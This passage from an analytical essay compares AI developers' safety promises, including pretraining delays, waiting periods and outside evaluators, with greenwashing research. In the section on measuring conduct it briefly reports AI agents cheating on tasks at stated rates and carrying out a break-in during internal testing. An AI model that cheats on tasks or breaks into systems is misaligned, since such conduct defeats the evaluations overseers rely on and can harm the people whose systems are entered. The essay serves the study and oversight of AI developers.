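Anthropic's November delay is different because no incident prompted it, according to a passage by Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). In that passage, Amodei mentions rivals mainly to show how much the delay sets Anthropic back, calling six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants other companies to do the same. It is too soon to know whether they will.

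Even this delay fits both accounts. Amodei presents it as an example for others, but in the 2016 model a company with a comfortable lead would delay even if it had no hope that others would follow. The pessimists would find it much harder to explain a voluntary delay by a developer that was behind. OpenAI's pauses might be examples, but they followed incidents that had also made it more dangerous to continue.

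AI developers have come closest to matching each other's promises on outside inspection. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar scheme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the assessors.

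OpenAI may have been following Anthropic. The resemblance could also be due to the White House, which had meanwhile published an accord recommending similar steps across the industry, or to METR, a shared adviser that Amodei had named in his essay as a possible evaluator. Amodei also asked governments to make rivals match Anthropic, which suggests that he doesn't expect its example alone to be enough.

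### How much time did the delay buy?

Anthropic announced a second measure on 30 November. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the abilities of later models. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The aim is to slow the loop in which AI helps build better AI.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effects using a forecasting model from his organisation, the AI Futures Project. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model to estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence:

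| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous abilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The six-week delay has such a small effect because Anthropic's other research continues, and pretraining can use the results when it starts in January. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait has a larger effect, provided the company keeps to it throughout the period of rapid progress, because it applies to every new model. But during each wait, researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

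These forecasts have wide margins of error, and their rough agreement is not independent confirmation because both sets come from one model. They still indicate the scale of the measures' effect. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and a delay of 37 days is about a tenth of a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and he thinks Anthropic is now offering to slow down to 85.

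A small effect also makes the delay weaker evidence of Anthropic's intentions. In economic models of greenwashing, a sacrifice shows good intentions only if a less responsible company would refuse to make it. A rival that cared little about safety might well accept a loss of two or three days in return for good publicity. But the commercial cost could be larger, since the next product may arrive six weeks late. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety projects.

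One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was safety-washing, which means presenting an AI company or its work as safer than the evidence supports. The commenter suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and already planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training. Another commenter replied that an employee would expose such a trick. Outsiders can't currently tell, because they don't know what Anthropic's schedule would have been without the delay, but an evaluator working inside the company could find out.

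### Comparing promises with conduct

Researchers who study greenwashing compare a disclosure score with a performance score. Several organisations now publish similar numbers about AI developers, but most of these measure what companies say rather than how they perform.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises that the White House negotiated in 2023. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On the promise to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

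The 11 companies that scored zero may still have protected their models. Wang and colleagues could score only what companies disclosed, and a company with excellent security may have good reason not to describe it. Subtracting these scores from a disclosure score would therefore mean subtracting one measure of disclosure from another.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, last updated in July 2026, has a similar problem. Outside experts grade the companies, relying heavily on public documents and the companies' survey answers. The grades cover published frameworks and openness as well as safety tests, so they resemble the ESG ratings that mix what a firm says with what it does. The grades can still show failures that all the companies share. In the December 2025 edition, no developer scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI more capable than people.

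Gray Swan, a security company, measures behaviour more directly. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, records how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%.

Both Google models come from a company with one safety framework, so a researcher would have to decide which of them represents Google. The table standardises the four companies' rates in the usual way, with the signs reversed so that a higher score means less cheating:

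| Company | Score using Gemini 4 Neon | Score using Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | +0.74 | +1.05 |
| Anthropic | +0.58 | +0.93 |
| Google | +0.39 | −1.20 |
| xAI | −1.72 | −0.77 |

Google's score falls by about 1.6 points when the researcher switches models, and xAI's rises by almost a full point even though Grok's behavior hasn't changed. With only four companies, one odd choice can change every company's gap, whereas it would hardly move the average across thousands of firms.

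Cheating on a task is also a different danger from those the frameworks mostly cover. A model that never cheats could still help someone make a biological weapon if its developer did a poor job of blocking such requests. Gray Swan also tests finished models, whereas the July break-in happened during internal testing. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the break-in, had the lowest cheating rate five months later. OpenAI may have improved a great deal, or the cheating rate and the break-in may have little to do with each other.

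Counting incidents would be no better. Anthropic found its three incidents by searching through 141,000 test runs, and a developer that never searched would have none to report and would look safer. Factories had a similar incentive not to measure their emissions until regulators made them do so in a standard way.

A more useful comparison would examine one precise promise at a time. Researchers could check whether a company ran the tests it had promised to run before a release, or whether Anthropic kept a new model away from research for the full 14 days. They could also check whether OpenAI met its target for alerts. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors, so a commercial rival would have a reason to do less of it. An evaluator with access to the logs could test such promises without reducing a company's safety to one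 number.

### What carries over from environmental claims

The distinction between copying and a shared cause applies equally to AI developers. A researcher who knew only the dates of the August and September pauses might conclude that Anthropic had copied OpenAI, although each company had recently discovered similar failures of its own.

The statistical methods do not transfer to AI because there are too few leading developers, perhaps half a dozen. But with so few companies, each can watch the others closely, which may make them more likely to match one another's promises. Researchers might learn more about these companies from internal emails than from regressions.

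Pollution happens every day, whereas the worst harms from AI have not happened. Observers can check within a year whether a cement maker kept a promise by looking at its emissions. But if an AI developer has released 20 powerful models without a catastrophe, that record is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk as high as about 14% per release. Careful and careless developers could therefore have identical records for years, which makes it hard for anyone to reward the careful ones. Smaller incidents help to distinguish them, but only if they have the same causes as the large ones.

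A scandal at one AI developer may affect its rivals much as a scandal at one carmaker does. Volkswagen's deception damaged other German carmakers, and Amodei wrote after the Hugging Face attack that every frontier developer should act as if it had happened to them. If the public blames the whole industry for one company's failure, each developer has a reason to want its rivals to be careful.

A shopper can hardly check the word "sustainable" on a shirt label, but many of the people AI developers want to impress are potential employees with the expertise to judge a technical safeguard. They also hear from friends at other companies. This makes Amodei's recruitment argument more plausible for AI than for clothing. Governments are an important audience too, and a convincing promise may persuade them that a law is unnecessary.

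Customers may push developers toward weaker safety promises. Some want a model that refuses fewer requests, much as drivers in New York wanted a garage that would pass their cars, and in both cases other people bear much of the risk. Outside evaluators could face the same pressure as the garages, because a developer that is free to choose its evaluator might replace a strict one with a more lenient one. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, but OpenAI still chose the assessors.
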